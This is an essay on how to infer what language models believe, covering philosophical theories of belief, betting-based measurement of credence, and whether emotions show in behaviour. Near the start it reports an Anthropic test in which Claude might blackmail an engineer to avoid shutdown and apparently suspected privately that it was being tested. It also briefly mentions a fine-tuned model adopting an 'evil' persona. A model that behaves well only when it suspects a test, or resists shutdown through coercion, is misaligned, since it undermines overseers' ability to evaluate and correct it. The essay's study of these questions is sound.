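# Inferring what AI systems believe: behaviour, self-reports and internal inspection

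## What does it mean to say that a language model believes something?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a piece of writing will continue. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude run on such models. People who build and use these models often describe them as believing, for example, that Paris is the capital of France or that a certain file is in a certain folder. Philosophers disagree about whether such descriptions are literally true. A more practical problem is how to find out what a model believes when its own statements may be unreliable.

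In one of Anthropic's simulated safety tests, Claude learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and comes across compromising information about that engineer. The testers watch whether it resorts to blackmail. In some runs it does not, and nothing it writes mentions any suspicion of a test. Yet *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when researchers used a tool that converts the model's internal numbers into English, the results included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". If Claude took the scenario to be staged, its good conduct is weaker evidence of what it would do in a real one. But the tool makes mistakes, such as inventing details that are not in the text, so the example shows only that Claude may have believed something it did not say. To judge whether it did, we need to know what it would mean for Claude to believe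 that it was in a test.

### From text to activations

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) uses the input "The cat sat on the". At the start, the vector for "cat" carries no information about its neighbours. The vectors pass through many layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets a token's vector draw on earlier tokens, so the vector for "sat" can come to reflect that a cat is doing the sitting. A further step in each layer refines each vector separately. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, including "mat", "banana" and "aardvark". Software picks a fairly probable one, adds it to the text and runs the process again.

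A model's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular text. Its weights are the numbers set during training that determine how it processes every text, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Researchers can record all of a model's activations, which nobody can do with a human brain. To find out what the activations contain, they often train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property from the activations alone. In an experiment that Goldstein and Levinstein discuss at length, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. They then trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, and the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time.

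However, a probe can detect information that the model never uses, so researchers also change the activations and see how the output changes. Suppose, as a simplification, that one number in a vector is 1 when a square is black, 0 when it is empty and −1 when it is white. If a researcher changes it from 1 to −1 and the model starts choosing moves that suit the altered board, the model was using that number to track the square. Steering is an intervention of this kind, in which the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations.

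### Propositions, attitudes and credences

A proposition is what a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. A propositional attitude is a state directed at a proposition, such as hoping, doubting or fearing that there is intelligent life near Alpha Centauri. Belief is the attitude of taking a proposition to be true. It need not involve reflection. In the sense described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006), people believe that they have heads, though they rarely think about it.

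Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system's attitude to a proposition matters as much as the proposition itself. Finding that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system would not show whether it represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if we knew the complete proposition, the system might take it to be true, aim at it, or merely suppose it for the sake of argument. For example, a model writing a detective story must represent murders that it has no reason to think took place.

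Belief also comes in degrees, called credences, which are expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. The standard way to make a credence precise is through bets. Someone who thinks a restaurant is three times as likely to be open as closed should pay up to $0.75 for a ticket that pays $1 if it is open and nothing otherwise, so their credence that it is open is 0.75. It is less clear how credence relates to plain belief. Someone with a lottery ticket may have a credence of 0.9999 that it will lose and still treat the matter as open, while firmly believing other things with less confidence.

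At any given moment, people are not thinking about most of what they believe. A belief is occurrent while it is active in thought, and standing, or dispositional, while it is merely available. Chalmers applies this distinction to neural networks, where occurrent states would be in the activations and standing ones in the weights. If that is right, a probe on activations can at best detect the beliefs active at that moment, and a model could have many standing beliefs that a given text does not activate.

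Asserting something is different from believing it. A Muscovite in 1937 might have believed that Stalin's purges were wrong and never said so. Training can create a similar gap in language models. After a model has learned to predict text, its developers usually train it further towards responses that human or AI raters score highly, and the highest-scoring answer may not be the one that the model's internal states best support. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model that contradicts itself across conversations could still have a steady view that it isn't stating.

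Carrying information is not enough for belief either. Smoke carries information about fire, and a thermometer carries information about temperature, but neither has beliefs. Under the strictest definition, from the philosopher Fred Dretske, a state carries the information that P if P is certain given the state and suitable background conditions. Later writers require only that the state make P more probable. The Othello model's activations clearly carry information about the board in this looser sense. Whether they amount to beliefs about the board depends on what else belief requires, and philosophers disagree about that.

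### Representationalism

Representationalists hold that to believe P is to have an internal state that represents P and plays the right causal role. The believer must be able to use that state to draw conclusions and to work out how to get what it wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy estimates that most contemporary philosophers of mind accept something close to this view. Jerry Fodor, its best-known defender, thought of such states as sentences in an inner language. Philosophers often say that a believed sentence is in the "belief box".

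For a language model, the evidence would be an activation pattern with the right content that demonstrably shapes what the model does. Suppose a user mentions a personal detail early in a conversation and the model makes use of it later. A representationalist, Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain, would want to find the representation of that detail at work in between. (How exacting the tests for such a state should be is a large question in itself.)

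On this account, a model's internal states can take precedence over its behaviour in determining what it believes. If a model keeps writing that a scenario is real but plans using an internal state that represents it as staged, then it believes the scenario is staged.

An inspection that finds nothing is harder to interpret. People believe that there are fewer than 9 planets, fewer than 10, and fewer than 11, but they probably don't store each of these beliefs separately. Representationalists usually reply that some beliefs are implicit, meaning that the mind can quickly derive them from what it does store. A harder case is a chess program that nearly always brings its queen out early, although no line of its code represents that aim. A representationalist who counts this as a belief has more or less adopted an account based only on patterns of behaviour.

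One kind of AI system has an almost literal belief box. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss "language agents", which combine a language model with a file of memories, goals and plans in ordinary English. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent's goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party. The program fed the goal and the agent's recent memories to the model, the model wrote a plan, and the agent went round inviting the other residents. The natural candidate for this agent's belief that P is a sentence in its memory file that means P. Anyone can open and read that file, but a language model on its own doesn't have one.

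### Dispositionalism

Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to act, speak and react in certain ways. Schwitzgebel's *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* uses the example of believing that plaid dungarees are hideous. Having this belief means being inclined to call them hideous if asked, to refuse to wear them, to think a little less of the taste of a friend who wears them, and so on indefinitely. It doesn't matter what produces these inclinations. On the purely behavioural form of the view, even a figure of solid balsa wood would have the belief if it somehow always acted as a believer does.

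For a dispositionalist, the evidence that a model believes something is a robust pattern of behaviour across many different situations, and no fact about the model's architecture could overrule the complete pattern. But testers see only a finite number of transcripts, and dispositions cover situations that have not come up yet. Activations can therefore be useful evidence even for a dispositionalist, much as a crack in a bridge is evidence of how the bridge will behave under a load it has not yet carried. An internal reading could properly change a tester's mind about what a model believes by changing what the tester expects the model to do.

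Schwitzgebel's own version also includes dispositions to have conscious experiences, such as a feeling of surprise. Behaviour alone cannot settle whether a system has these dispositions. On this view, a being that behaved like a believer but had no conscious experience would be a borderline believer at most. Schwitzgebel expects experts to disagree about consciousness in AI for a long time, and so offers the term "belief*" for the behavioural part alone.

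### Interpretationism

Interpretationists hold that a system has whatever beliefs the best rational interpretation of its behaviour assigns to it. Daniel Dennett called this method of interpretation the intentional stance. Suppose a neighbour boards up her windows, buys provisions and makes phone calls. An observer who assumes that she wants to be safe and believes a hurricane is coming can make sense of all this and predict what else she will do. For Dennett, to have beliefs is to behave in patterns that this method captures well. Donald Davidson similarly thought that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs "is all there is to learn".

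If two models would behave identically in every possible circumstance, a strict interpretationist has to say that they believe the same things, even if their activations are quite different. On this view, a probe cannot find an extra belief that makes no difference to behaviour, and a probe that seemed to find one would have found something else. Dennett and Davidson both accept that if two incompatible interpretations fit all the behaviour equally well, there may be no fact about which is correct.

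This is less sweeping than it sounds, because "behaviour" covers everything the system would do, not only what it did in one transcript. Even on Davidson's view, Claude's silence in the blackmail test doesn't settle whether it believed it was being tested. If it behaved differently whenever a scenario looked artificial, the best interpretation of all its behaviour might well be that it believes such scenarios are tests. A tester who sees only some of that behaviour could miss a belief that an ideal interpreter would find. Some philosophers in this tradition also give the interpreter more evidence. Chalmers explains that Davidson's interpreter works from behaviour alone, while David Lewis, replying to Davidson in 1974, started from all the physical facts about the person. Lewis's interpreter could therefore use a model's activations from the start.

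Representationalists would not call a representation a belief either if it never affected anything a model did, because it could hardly play the causal role they require. The remaining dispute is mainly about cases where the same behaviour could come from different internal states. Goldstein and Levinstein think that representationalists will have an easier time with language models, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model and because its behaviour is unstable, so that a small change in the wording of a question can change the answer. They find strong evidence that models represent the world, but only suggestive evidence that models have the steady dispositions to act that belief also requires.

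### Scepticism and quasi-belief

Some doubt that the word "belief" applies to language models at all. In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Shanahan (2022) urges readers to remember that a bare model estimates what text is likely to come next. When asked which country lies south of Rwanda, it produces "Burundi". It completes "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star" by the same process. Shanahan argues that knowing which word tends to follow doesn't amount to knowing a fact about Africa. He compares the model to an encyclopedia, which stores knowledge but doesn't believe its entries. He thinks a system can have beliefs about the world only if it can check them against the world and revise them.

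That requirement applies to whole systems, and Shanahan grants that some come closer to meeting it than others. A simple question-answering chatbot fails it. Talk of belief is a little less misleading for a system that consults outside sources and corrects itself. Cameras or a robot body could bring a system closer still, although Shanahan remained cautious about the robots of the time. Agents that write code and can delete files, like the Claude models in Anthropic's tests, already differ from the bare model that the argument is mainly about.

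The argument about the bare model can also be challenged. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can help a system predict text, since a system continuing a physics textbook would do better with some grasp of physics. The Othello model supports them, because it was trained to predict the next move and came to track the board. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, objects to the step from "it only predicts tokens" to "it has no beliefs". For Shevlin, belief is a "shallow" concept that largely does not depend on how a system works inside, and it may apply to language models to a limited degree. A representationalist would not accept that, so this reply to the sceptic depends on the same dispute about what belief is.

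Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes a term that researchers can use while the debate over belief continues. A system has a *quasi-belief* that P if its behaviour can be interpreted as that of something that believes P. Interpretationists define belief itself in the same words, but Chalmers uses them only to define the new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Two programmers can then ask whether a model quasi-believes that it is writing code for Linux or for Windows, which affects the commands it will use, without first agreeing on the nature of mind.

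Quasi-beliefs are defined by behaviour, so a system cannot have one that leaves no trace in its actual or potential behaviour. This limits the term's usefulness for studying hidden states. For work on internals, Chalmers instead uses "generalized" propositional attitudes, a loose category that includes even a thermostat's representation that the room is at 60 degrees.

### Which entity would have the belief?

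In the sentence "Claude believes that this is a test", it is not obvious what "Claude" refers to. Chalmers argues that it is not the trained model, because a model is an abstract function that does not change during a conversation, and because it behaves so differently in different contexts that no single set of beliefs fits. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since one conversation may run on machines in New York, then Texas, then California, and a single chip serves many conversations at once.

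The remaining candidate for the believer is something like the conversation. On the virtual instance view, the believer is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it runs on. Chalmers prefers the *thread*, which can survive even when a company's software switches to a different model halfway through. Jonathan Birch objects that almost nothing except the transcript connects one step of a conversation to the next, and that this is too little to sustain a continuing mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model draws on far more from earlier steps than the transcript contains. By their count, when Llama 3 70B, a mid-sized model from Meta, predicts the token after position 101, it uses 64,000 separate channels from earlier positions, each carrying a list of 128 numbers.

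Beckmann and Butlin also take seriously the idea that the persona, the character a model adopts, could be what holds the beliefs. A model trained on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can take on a broadly "evil" character that also appears in unrelated conversations. A persona with beliefs might exist within one conversation, or wherever the model adopts the same character.

How to read the evidence depends on what counts as the believer. If a model affirms a claim in one conversation and denies it in another, there may be one inconsistent believer or two consistent ones. Similarly, a probe trained on activations from thousands of conversations may combine the states of thousands of believers, some of them fictional characters.

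## Why can no single behaviour show what someone believes?

In the middle of the twentieth century, some philosophers held a stricter version of dispositionalism called analytical behaviourism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as a theory about what mental words mean. On this theory, to say that someone believes it will rain is to say how that person tends to behave. If the theory were right, we could list the behaviour that amounts to having each belief. In 1957 Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each argued that nobody could write such a list, because what a belief makes people do depends on what they want and what else they believe.

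### The gardener and the aunt

Geach was replying to Gilbert Ryle, the philosopher most closely associated with behaviourism. Ryle had written that a gardener who expects rain leaves the watering can in the toolshed, keeps a coat handy and beds out more seedlings. *Ryle's Behaviorism* (Place, 1999) quotes Geach's answer that these actions point to an expectation of rain only if the gardener wants the garden to do well, and a resentful servant might want it ruined. Geach's other example was Samuel Johnson, who did penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter and may have begun by standing bareheaded, waiting for a shower. Nobody could tell from this that Johnson expected rain without knowing that he wanted to do penance.

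In *Perceiving*, Chisholm tried to define belief in terms of behaviour, but each time he fixed a problem with the definition he had to use a word for perception, belief or desire. He started with expectation, which he thought the easiest case. Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within twenty-five minutes. Perhaps this means that he is in a bodily state that meeting her would satisfy, or that failing to meet her would upset. But if he meets her and takes her for someone else, the meeting won't satisfy anything. The definition therefore has to say that he recognises her, which means that he believes she is his aunt. If he meets her at the station while thinking that he is at the bus terminal, he may be surprised to see her, so the definition also has to mention where he believes he is. And if he isn't looking for her, or wants something else more, he may not react at all,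 so it has to mention what he is looking for and what he wants.

The argument runs as follows:

1. What a belief leads someone to do depends on what that person wants.
2. It also depends on what else the person believes.
3. The same belief can occur alongside very different wants and other beliefs.
4. A definition of a belief by behaviour must therefore say which wants and other beliefs accompany it.
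5. Nobody can define those wants and other beliefs by behaviour without meeting the same problem again.

It follows that no behaviour, described without mental words, defines a belief. (Whether the same is true of emotions is a separate question.)

### Do the premises hold?

Premise 1, about wants, is hard to deny. Most people who thought a cup contained hemlock would not drink from it. Socrates drank the hemlock although he believed it would kill him. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, use this case against Schwitzgebel, who treats such behaviour as an exception. On his account, a belief has typical effects, other things being equal, just as a hot-tempered person typically flares up but may keep quiet in front of a stern authority.

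Moore and Botterill reply that beliefs seem tied to particular behaviour only when nearly everyone shares the relevant wants, as with the belief that there is beer in the fridge. Someone who believes that it is 6.30 a.m. may get up to catch a train or stay in bed, depending on what they want. The belief that Napoleon died on St Helena leads most people to do nothing. Schwitzgebel could answer that people who hold this last belief would still have private reactions, such as surprise on reading that Napoleon died in Paris. That may save his account of what belief is, but it doesn't help an observer who sees only outward behaviour.

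Premise 2, about other beliefs, is equally secure. Place points out that we cannot predict what people will do from what they want unless we also know what they think will bring it about. Chisholm makes a similar point against the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite, who suggested that to believe something is to act in ways that would serve one's aims if it were true. Some people who went over Niagara Falls wanted to survive and correctly believed that the water at the foot was deep. Going over did not serve their aim, presumably because some of their other beliefs were wrong.

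Premises 3 and 4 add little that is controversial, but people can infer too much from them. Place compares belief and desire to the quantities in Ohm's law. The current in a wire depends on both the voltage across it and its resistance, so neither alone predicts the current. Resistance is still a disposition of the wire, and beliefs could likewise be dispositions even though they produce behaviour only in combination with desires. But an engineer who reads 2 amps on an ammeter cannot tell from that alone whether there are 10 volts across 5 ohms or 20 volts across 10 ohms.

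Premise 5 is the weakest. Schlosser's *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable* points to a way of defining several mental states at once, which David Lewis introduced in 1972. In a much simplified version for rain, there are two states, *x* and *y*, such that dark clouds tend to cause *x*, past soakings tend to cause *y*, and *x* and *y* together tend to make a person take an umbrella. Believing that it will rain is being in state *x*, and wanting to stay dry is being in state *y*. The definition contains no mental words, and it isn't circular, because it defines the belief and the desire together. Chisholm and Geach ruled out only defining them one at a time.

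Schlosser's version, however, no longer defines beliefs and desires by outward behaviour alone. It also refers to the internal properties that underlie a person's dispositions, as a glass's molecular structure underlies its fragility. And because it defines beliefs and desires together, an observer who relies on it still has to infer them together.

### The umbrella

A small calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that a person carries an umbrella whenever

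*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the person's credence that it will rain, *L* is the loss from getting wet and *c* is the cost of carrying the umbrella. Anna is fairly sure that it will rain, with a credence of 0.8, but she doesn't much mind getting wet, so her loss is 5. Tom thinks rain unlikely, with a credence of 0.2, but he is wearing a suede jacket and his loss is 20. For both of them *p* × *L* is 4. Both take the umbrella when carrying it costs less than 4, and both leave it at home when carrying it costs more.

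An observer could offer them a hundred umbrellas of different weights and learn only that credence multiplied by loss is 4. A credence of 0.5 with a loss of 8 would produce the same choices as a credence of 0.1 with a loss of 40. More observations of this kind would measure the product more precisely but would not separate credence from loss.

Frank Ramsey had met the same difficulty in *Truth and Probability*, an essay of 1926 that tried to measure degrees of belief by their effect on action. A traveller at a crossroads thinks that one road is probably right, and sees someone across the fields who would know. The surer the traveller is, the less far it is worth walking to ask. If *d* is the greatest distance that the traveller would walk, Ramsey's formula for the credence is

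*p* = 1 − *f*(*d*) / (*r* − *w*)

where *f*(*d*) is the cost of the walk, *r* is the value of arriving at the right place and *w* is the value of arriving at the wrong one. If the walk costs 2 and arriving at the right place matters by 10, the credence is 0.8. If it matters by only 4, the same walk implies a credence of 0.5. The formula gives the credence only to someone who already knows the values.

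### The escape by bets

Ramsey solved this with a bet in which the values cancel out. He began with what he called ethically neutral propositions, whose truth or falsity the person does not care about. Suppose *n* is one of these, and the person prefers a holiday to a book. We offer a choice between "the holiday if *n*, the book if not" and "the book if *n*, the holiday if not". If the person has no preference between the two, their credence in *n* must be 0.5, since with any other credence they would prefer the bet they thought more likely to give them the holiday.

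That even chance can then be used to measure values. Suppose someone is indifferent between "A if *n*, D if not" and "B if *n*, C if not". Since *n* is as likely as not, A and D together must be worth as much to them as B and C together, so the gap in value between A and B equals the gap between C and D. With enough such comparisons, we can place all outcomes on a numerical scale, then use the scale to work out the person's credence in any other proposition. If they are indifferent between a sure outcome worth 8 and a gamble worth 10 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't, their credence in rain is 0.8.

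The statistician Leonard Savage developed the approach in 1954 by letting people choose among bets that pay different prizes in different states of the world. If each prize is worth the same to the person in every state, only one set of credences fits the choices. This would distinguish Anna from Tom, because Anna should pay up to $8 for a ticket that pays $10 if it rains, while Tom should pay up to $2.

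But the result depends on a dollar being worth as much to Tom in the rain as in the dry. If a dollar were worth sixteen times as much to him in the rain, he too would pay up to $8, with his credence still at 0.2. Tsakas (2025) gives the general rule in *Belief identification by proxy*. We can replace a person's true credences with any others, so long as none is zero, and still get the same choices among bets if we multiply the value of every prize in each state by the old credence divided by the new one. This keeps each product of credence and value the same. Even a complete record of those choices would therefore not show which credences were the real ones.

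Tsakas's main example is a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he doesn't recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, her credence in his recovery is 0.9. If money is worth three times as much to her when he is well, because they can enjoy it together, her credence is only 0.75.

A person's choices can sometimes show that the assumption fails, but not always. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines Mr Smith, whose wife is to have a dangerous operation. If her death would make him more cautious with money, his bets at different stakes will seem to imply different opinions about her chances, and an observer will notice the inconsistency. But suppose he thinks her chances are even, and that if she died he would enjoy everything half as much. His bets then satisfy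 all of Savage's conditions, yet Savage's method assigns him a credence of two-thirds that she will survive. If he would not care about money at all after her death, his bets would still look consistent, but the method would wrongly assign him certainty that she will live.

In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, Savage called the problem serious but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

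Ramsey's version is not clearly safer. It requires people to rank whole possible worlds. Ramsey also imagined an experimenter who had the power of the Almighty and whose subjects believed this, which already assumes something about their beliefs. Baccelli argues that Ramsey's approach either cannot express the problem or is vulnerable to it too. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a version that doesn't need neutral propositions.

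Others have tried using a wider set of choices. Tsakas adds a second question in which the person has no stake. The paralysed man has an even chance of receiving an experimental drug or a placebo, and his wife doesn't care which he received once she knows whether he has recovered. Her bets on whether he received the drug can therefore reveal her credence that he did, which is 0.8 if he recovers and 0.4 if he doesn't. Since her overall credence that he received the drug is 0.5, her overall credence in recovery must be 0.25. Her credence in recovery on the placebo is then 0.1, which is also her credence in recovery before anyone mentioned a drug. The method assumes that she has no stake in the drug itself, that she accepts the even odds and that she thinks a placebo makes no difference. Tsakas grants that ordinary choice data cannot confirm any of these assumptions.

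*A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* goes further by letting people choose both actions and bets in response to what they observe. In that model, bets whose value is the same in every state can be identified from the pattern of choices. Baccelli has also argued, in a later reappraisal, that the problem can be solved even when the person has no influence over the outcome. So the limit applies to choices among ordinary bets, but may not apply to every possible set of choices. An experimenter who tells a language model what each outcome is worth relies on the cruder assumption that the model values the outcomes as instructed.

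### Sincere assertion

Speech seems to be an exception. People who believe that the capital of Norway used to be called Christiania rarely act on that belief, but they will generally say so if asked. Speech is also far more precise than other behaviour. Wright (1978), reviewing Donald Davidson's work, discusses the point that only language can distinguish beliefs about the same thing under different descriptions. In an example of Chisholm's, most people in 1944 knew that Eisenhower was in command, but they did not know that the man who would succeed Truman as president was in command, although this was the same man. Saluting him would not show which of the two things someone believed, but they could easily say which.

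However, asserting something is an action, and people do it for reasons. Someone who believes a claim may lie when asked about it, or may answer "What's it to you?" Moore and Botterill note that assertion matches belief only in people who want to be truthful and informative. Restricting the definition to sincere assertions brings in both a belief and a desire, because to speak sincerely is to say what one believes out of a desire to speak truly. An honest person who thinks the bridge is safe and a liar who thinks it is not may both say "The bridge is safe", so the words fit two combinations of belief and desire, as the umbrella did with Anna and Tom.

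The speaker's other beliefs matter too, including beliefs about what the words apply to. Chisholm discusses a proposal by Rudolf Carnap that a word's meaning for a speaker is the condition an object must meet for the speaker to be willing to apply the word to it. Suppose Karl, a German speaker, mistakes a fox for a dog and says yes when asked "Hund?" On Carnap's proposal, the fox would then count as a "Hund" in Karl's language. To avoid this, we have to say that Karl applies the word to whatever he *believes* to be a dog. Carnap later conceded that a definition of what words designate should use the notion of belief.

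Assertions can still be good evidence of belief. When a stranger asks for directions, most people usually want to answer truthfully, and they share a language with the stranger. An observer who has good reason to assume both can learn more from one sentence than from a week of watching. With a language model, the assumption of truthfulness needs separate support, because training may have shaped its answers to please raters.

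### Bennett's reply from animal minds

Animals cannot tell researchers what they believe, so researchers have to rely on other behaviour. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, starts from the same point as Chisholm and Geach, that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and vice versa. If we were free to attribute any belief and any desire, we could say that a monkey screamed at an eagle because it wanted to eat the eagle and thought the scream would kill it.

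Bennett limits this freedom in two ways. The beliefs we attribute to an animal should have some connection with what it can sense in its surroundings. The basic desires we attribute to it should stay fairly constant unless something we can discover has changed them, as when a hungry animal has just eaten its fill. If two interpretations still fit, we should look for or create a situation in which they predict different behaviour.

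This works well in the umbrella example. On a day when it is already pouring outside the window, Anna and Tom must both have a credence in rain of about 1, so Anna will carry an umbrella that costs up to 5 and Tom one that costs up to 20. These figures are their losses from getting wet. Dividing the 4 from the earlier mornings by each loss gives their credences then, which were 0.8 for Anna (4/5) and 0.2 for Tom (4/20). The calculation uses both of Bennett's limits, since it assumes that they can see the rain and that they mind getting wet as much on that day as they did before.

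Bennett gives the example of an animal that makes a certain cry when a dark shape appears in the sky. This might be a reflex. To find out, we vary the circumstances. Suppose the animal also makes the cry in response to a smell, a rustle and dozens of other things that have nothing in common except that each is evidence of a predator. The simplest explanation is then that the animal thinks a predator is nearby. The evidence for this is what the triggers have in common, and no single cry can show it because any one of them could be a reflex.

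Bennett acknowledged that the method has limits. Suppose we want to know whether the animal cries out to make its companions hide or to make them *think* that there is a predator. If they always respond by hiding, the two hypotheses predict the same cries. We could tell the hypotheses apart only if the companions used the same information in many different ways, and Bennett suspected that this might be beyond any actual non-human animal.

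His assumption about stable desires also rests on evolution. An animal whose basic wants changed rapidly and without visible cause would be impossible to predict, and he thinks evolution has produced no such animals. Language models have no comparable history, and a few words in a prompt can change what a model appears to aim at. A tester who combines evidence from different conversations needs some other reason to think the model's aims stayed the same.

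### One act or all of them?

The 1957 argument shows only that no single act is enough to establish what someone believes. The stronger conclusion, that no amount of behaviour is enough, would hold only if there were rival interpretations of a person's beliefs that predicted the same behaviour in every possible situation.

The results about bets come closest, but they cover only some kinds of choice. Tsakas observes that the rival accounts of the wife's credence all predict the same insurance decisions but differ in what they predict about whether she will book a holiday for next summer. If so, her holiday plans provide evidence about her credence that her bets cannot. Interpreting those plans requires further assumptions, such as whether she would want to travel without her husband. An observer can test these assumptions against more of her behaviour, but must always take something for granted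 while testing the rest.

Two rival accounts of what someone believes might predict the same behaviour in every situation. Bennett imagines an animal that can count to three and can also tell whether two larger groups are equal in number. It may have no concept of four, or it may have the concept but a block stops it from using the concept for anything except comparing groups. These accounts predict identical behaviour, and Bennett prefers the simpler one unless a well-supported theory of how the animal's beliefs lead to one another gives a reason to accept the block.

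Interpretationists and representationalists would disagree about whether the choice between such rivals has a right answer, and Bennett was torn. He imagined finding that an animal's apparently unified behaviour came from thousands of separate mechanisms, each linking one input to one output, with nothing inside the animal responsible for the overall pattern. He asked whether we would still say that the animal believed anything, and was sometimes strongly inclined to answer "Why not?"

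## Do emotions show themselves in behaviour when beliefs do not?

A hiker who meets a grizzly bear on the trail will usually look frightened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) lists the parts of such an episode: the hiker sees the bear as dangerous, the heart speeds up, the upper eyelids rise, the jaw drops, attention fixes on the bear and the hiker tends to flee. An onlooker could recognise the fear without knowing anything else about the hiker. The belief that there is a bear on the trail has no such pattern, because how people act on a belief depends on what they want.

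This suggests that emotions are easier to read from behaviour than beliefs. Nobody seems to have made that argument about AI systems, but philosophers and psychologists have defended each of its premises as they apply to people.

### The case for a difference

The psychologist Paul Ekman argued that there are six "basic" emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise), each with its own triggers, bodily changes and facial expression. He argued that these responses unfold involuntarily within a split second. The main evidence comes from studies in which people look at pictures of faces and say what emotion they see, a technique Charles Darwin described in 1872. Participants from dozens of countries have largely agreed with one another.

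An emotion also seems to bring its own aim. John Dewey wrote in 1895 that to call someone angry is mainly to say that the person has "assumed a readiness to act in certain ways". Scarantino defends a modern version of this idea in *The Motivational Theory of Emotions*. On such a view, fear already aims at safety, so a frightened person needs no separate desire to act. By contrast, people can judge that someone has wronged them without being inclined to do anything about it.

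In 1991 the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse collected examples of actions that people perform out of emotion and not as a means to anything, such as kicking a door in anger or jumping up and down for joy. These examples suggest that people can act on an emotion without a belief about what the action will achieve. On Hursthouse's account, the person who kicks the door usually does want to kick it, so the examples don't show that people can act on an emotion without a desire. *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* goes further, arguing that pairs of beliefs and desires are neither necessary nor sufficient to cause emotional actions. But even if emotional actions do require desires, emotions could be easier than beliefs to infer from behaviour, provided the desire comes with the emotion. Someone who sees a person flee in fear would then have less to infer than someone who sees a person take an umbrella.

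People also seem to use different evidence for beliefs and for emotions. Bricker (2022), in *I Hear You Feel Confident*, points out that we often infer what others believe from what they can see. If Lucy has a clear view of three bananas on a table, we assume she believes there are three, even before she does anything. It is harder to infer an emotion from its cause. If someone spills water on Lucy, she might be annoyed, angry or amused, so we look at her face or listen to her voice.

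The counterpart of Lucy's view of the table is a language model's prompt and training data. *Did you lie?* (2026) discusses inferring a model's beliefs from both. This inference assumes that the model accepts the claims it is given, but the model may not fully adopt false or implausible ones.

*Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) comes closest to a direct test on AI agents. It covers more than 1.5 million behaviour sequences from agents with 36 different profiles. Classifiers trained on these sequences identified an agent's motivation with 98–100% accuracy, but its "belief system" with at most 34% accuracy. However, the motivations were goals and the belief systems were moral outlooks such as "Lawful Neutral" and "Chaotic Evil", so the experiment tested neither emotion nor belief in a proposition.

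### Objections from human psychology

Faces are a poorer guide to emotion than Ekman's theory implies. A 2019 review by Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues found that faces track emotions only weakly. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* (2021) analysed photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios that covered 13 emotions. Only fear, happiness and surprise came with even moderately reliable facial movements. Jealousy, envy and regret appear to have no distinctive facial expression, according to *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions*. Critics add that experiments like Ekman's exaggerate how much viewers agree on which emotion a face shows, because viewers choose from a short list of emotions and the faces are often posed by actors.

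Defenders of the traditional view can reply that people have the typical reaction and then mask it, but masking makes emotions hard to read, just as lying makes beliefs hard to read. A frightened officer who wants to reassure the troops may keep a steady face, and a salesperson may fake delight. The psychologist Alan Fridlund went further and argued that people produce facial displays for an audience when they expect to benefit. If so, a scowl depends on what someone wants and what they believe about the people watching, so the observer again has several unknowns to infer.

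Many emotions seem to involve beliefs. Martha Nussbaum and Robert Solomon held that emotions are a kind of judgement, so that to be angry with someone is to judge that they have wronged you. If they are right, anyone who can see that a person is angry can also see something that the person believes. But people can be afraid of flying while judging it to be safe, and it seems wrong to say that they simply hold two contradictory beliefs.

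A more modest view is that beliefs help to cause emotions. In an example from the psychologist Rainer Reisenzein, someone who expects their favourite candidate to lose an election learns that she has won. They feel surprise because the news conflicts with what they believed, and pleasure because it matches what they wanted. Surprise therefore complicates the idea that emotions show themselves in behaviour and beliefs do not, because it has a fairly recognisable expression and reveals an earlier belief, whatever the person wanted to happen.

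McCormick, in *The divide between belief and emotion is an illusion*, counts belief as an emotion, alongside fear, anger, curiosity and contentment. For McCormick, to believe something is to feel that one is representing the world accurately. If belief is an emotion, though, it is one of those that behaviour shows least clearly, because someone who feels that their picture of the world is accurate may sit quite still, as a contented person may.

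Bricker also cites evidence that credence shows outwardly. Xiaoming Jiang and Marc Pell found that listeners can judge quickly and accurately, from tone of voice alone, how confident a speaker is. Pitch tends to fall when speakers are sure and rise when they are not. The brain seems to process these cues much as it processes emotional ones, and patients with Parkinson's disease or damage to the right side of the brain tend to have trouble with both. Bricker concludes that people track credence as if it were an emotion, and argues that credence is probably a different kind of state from plain belief.

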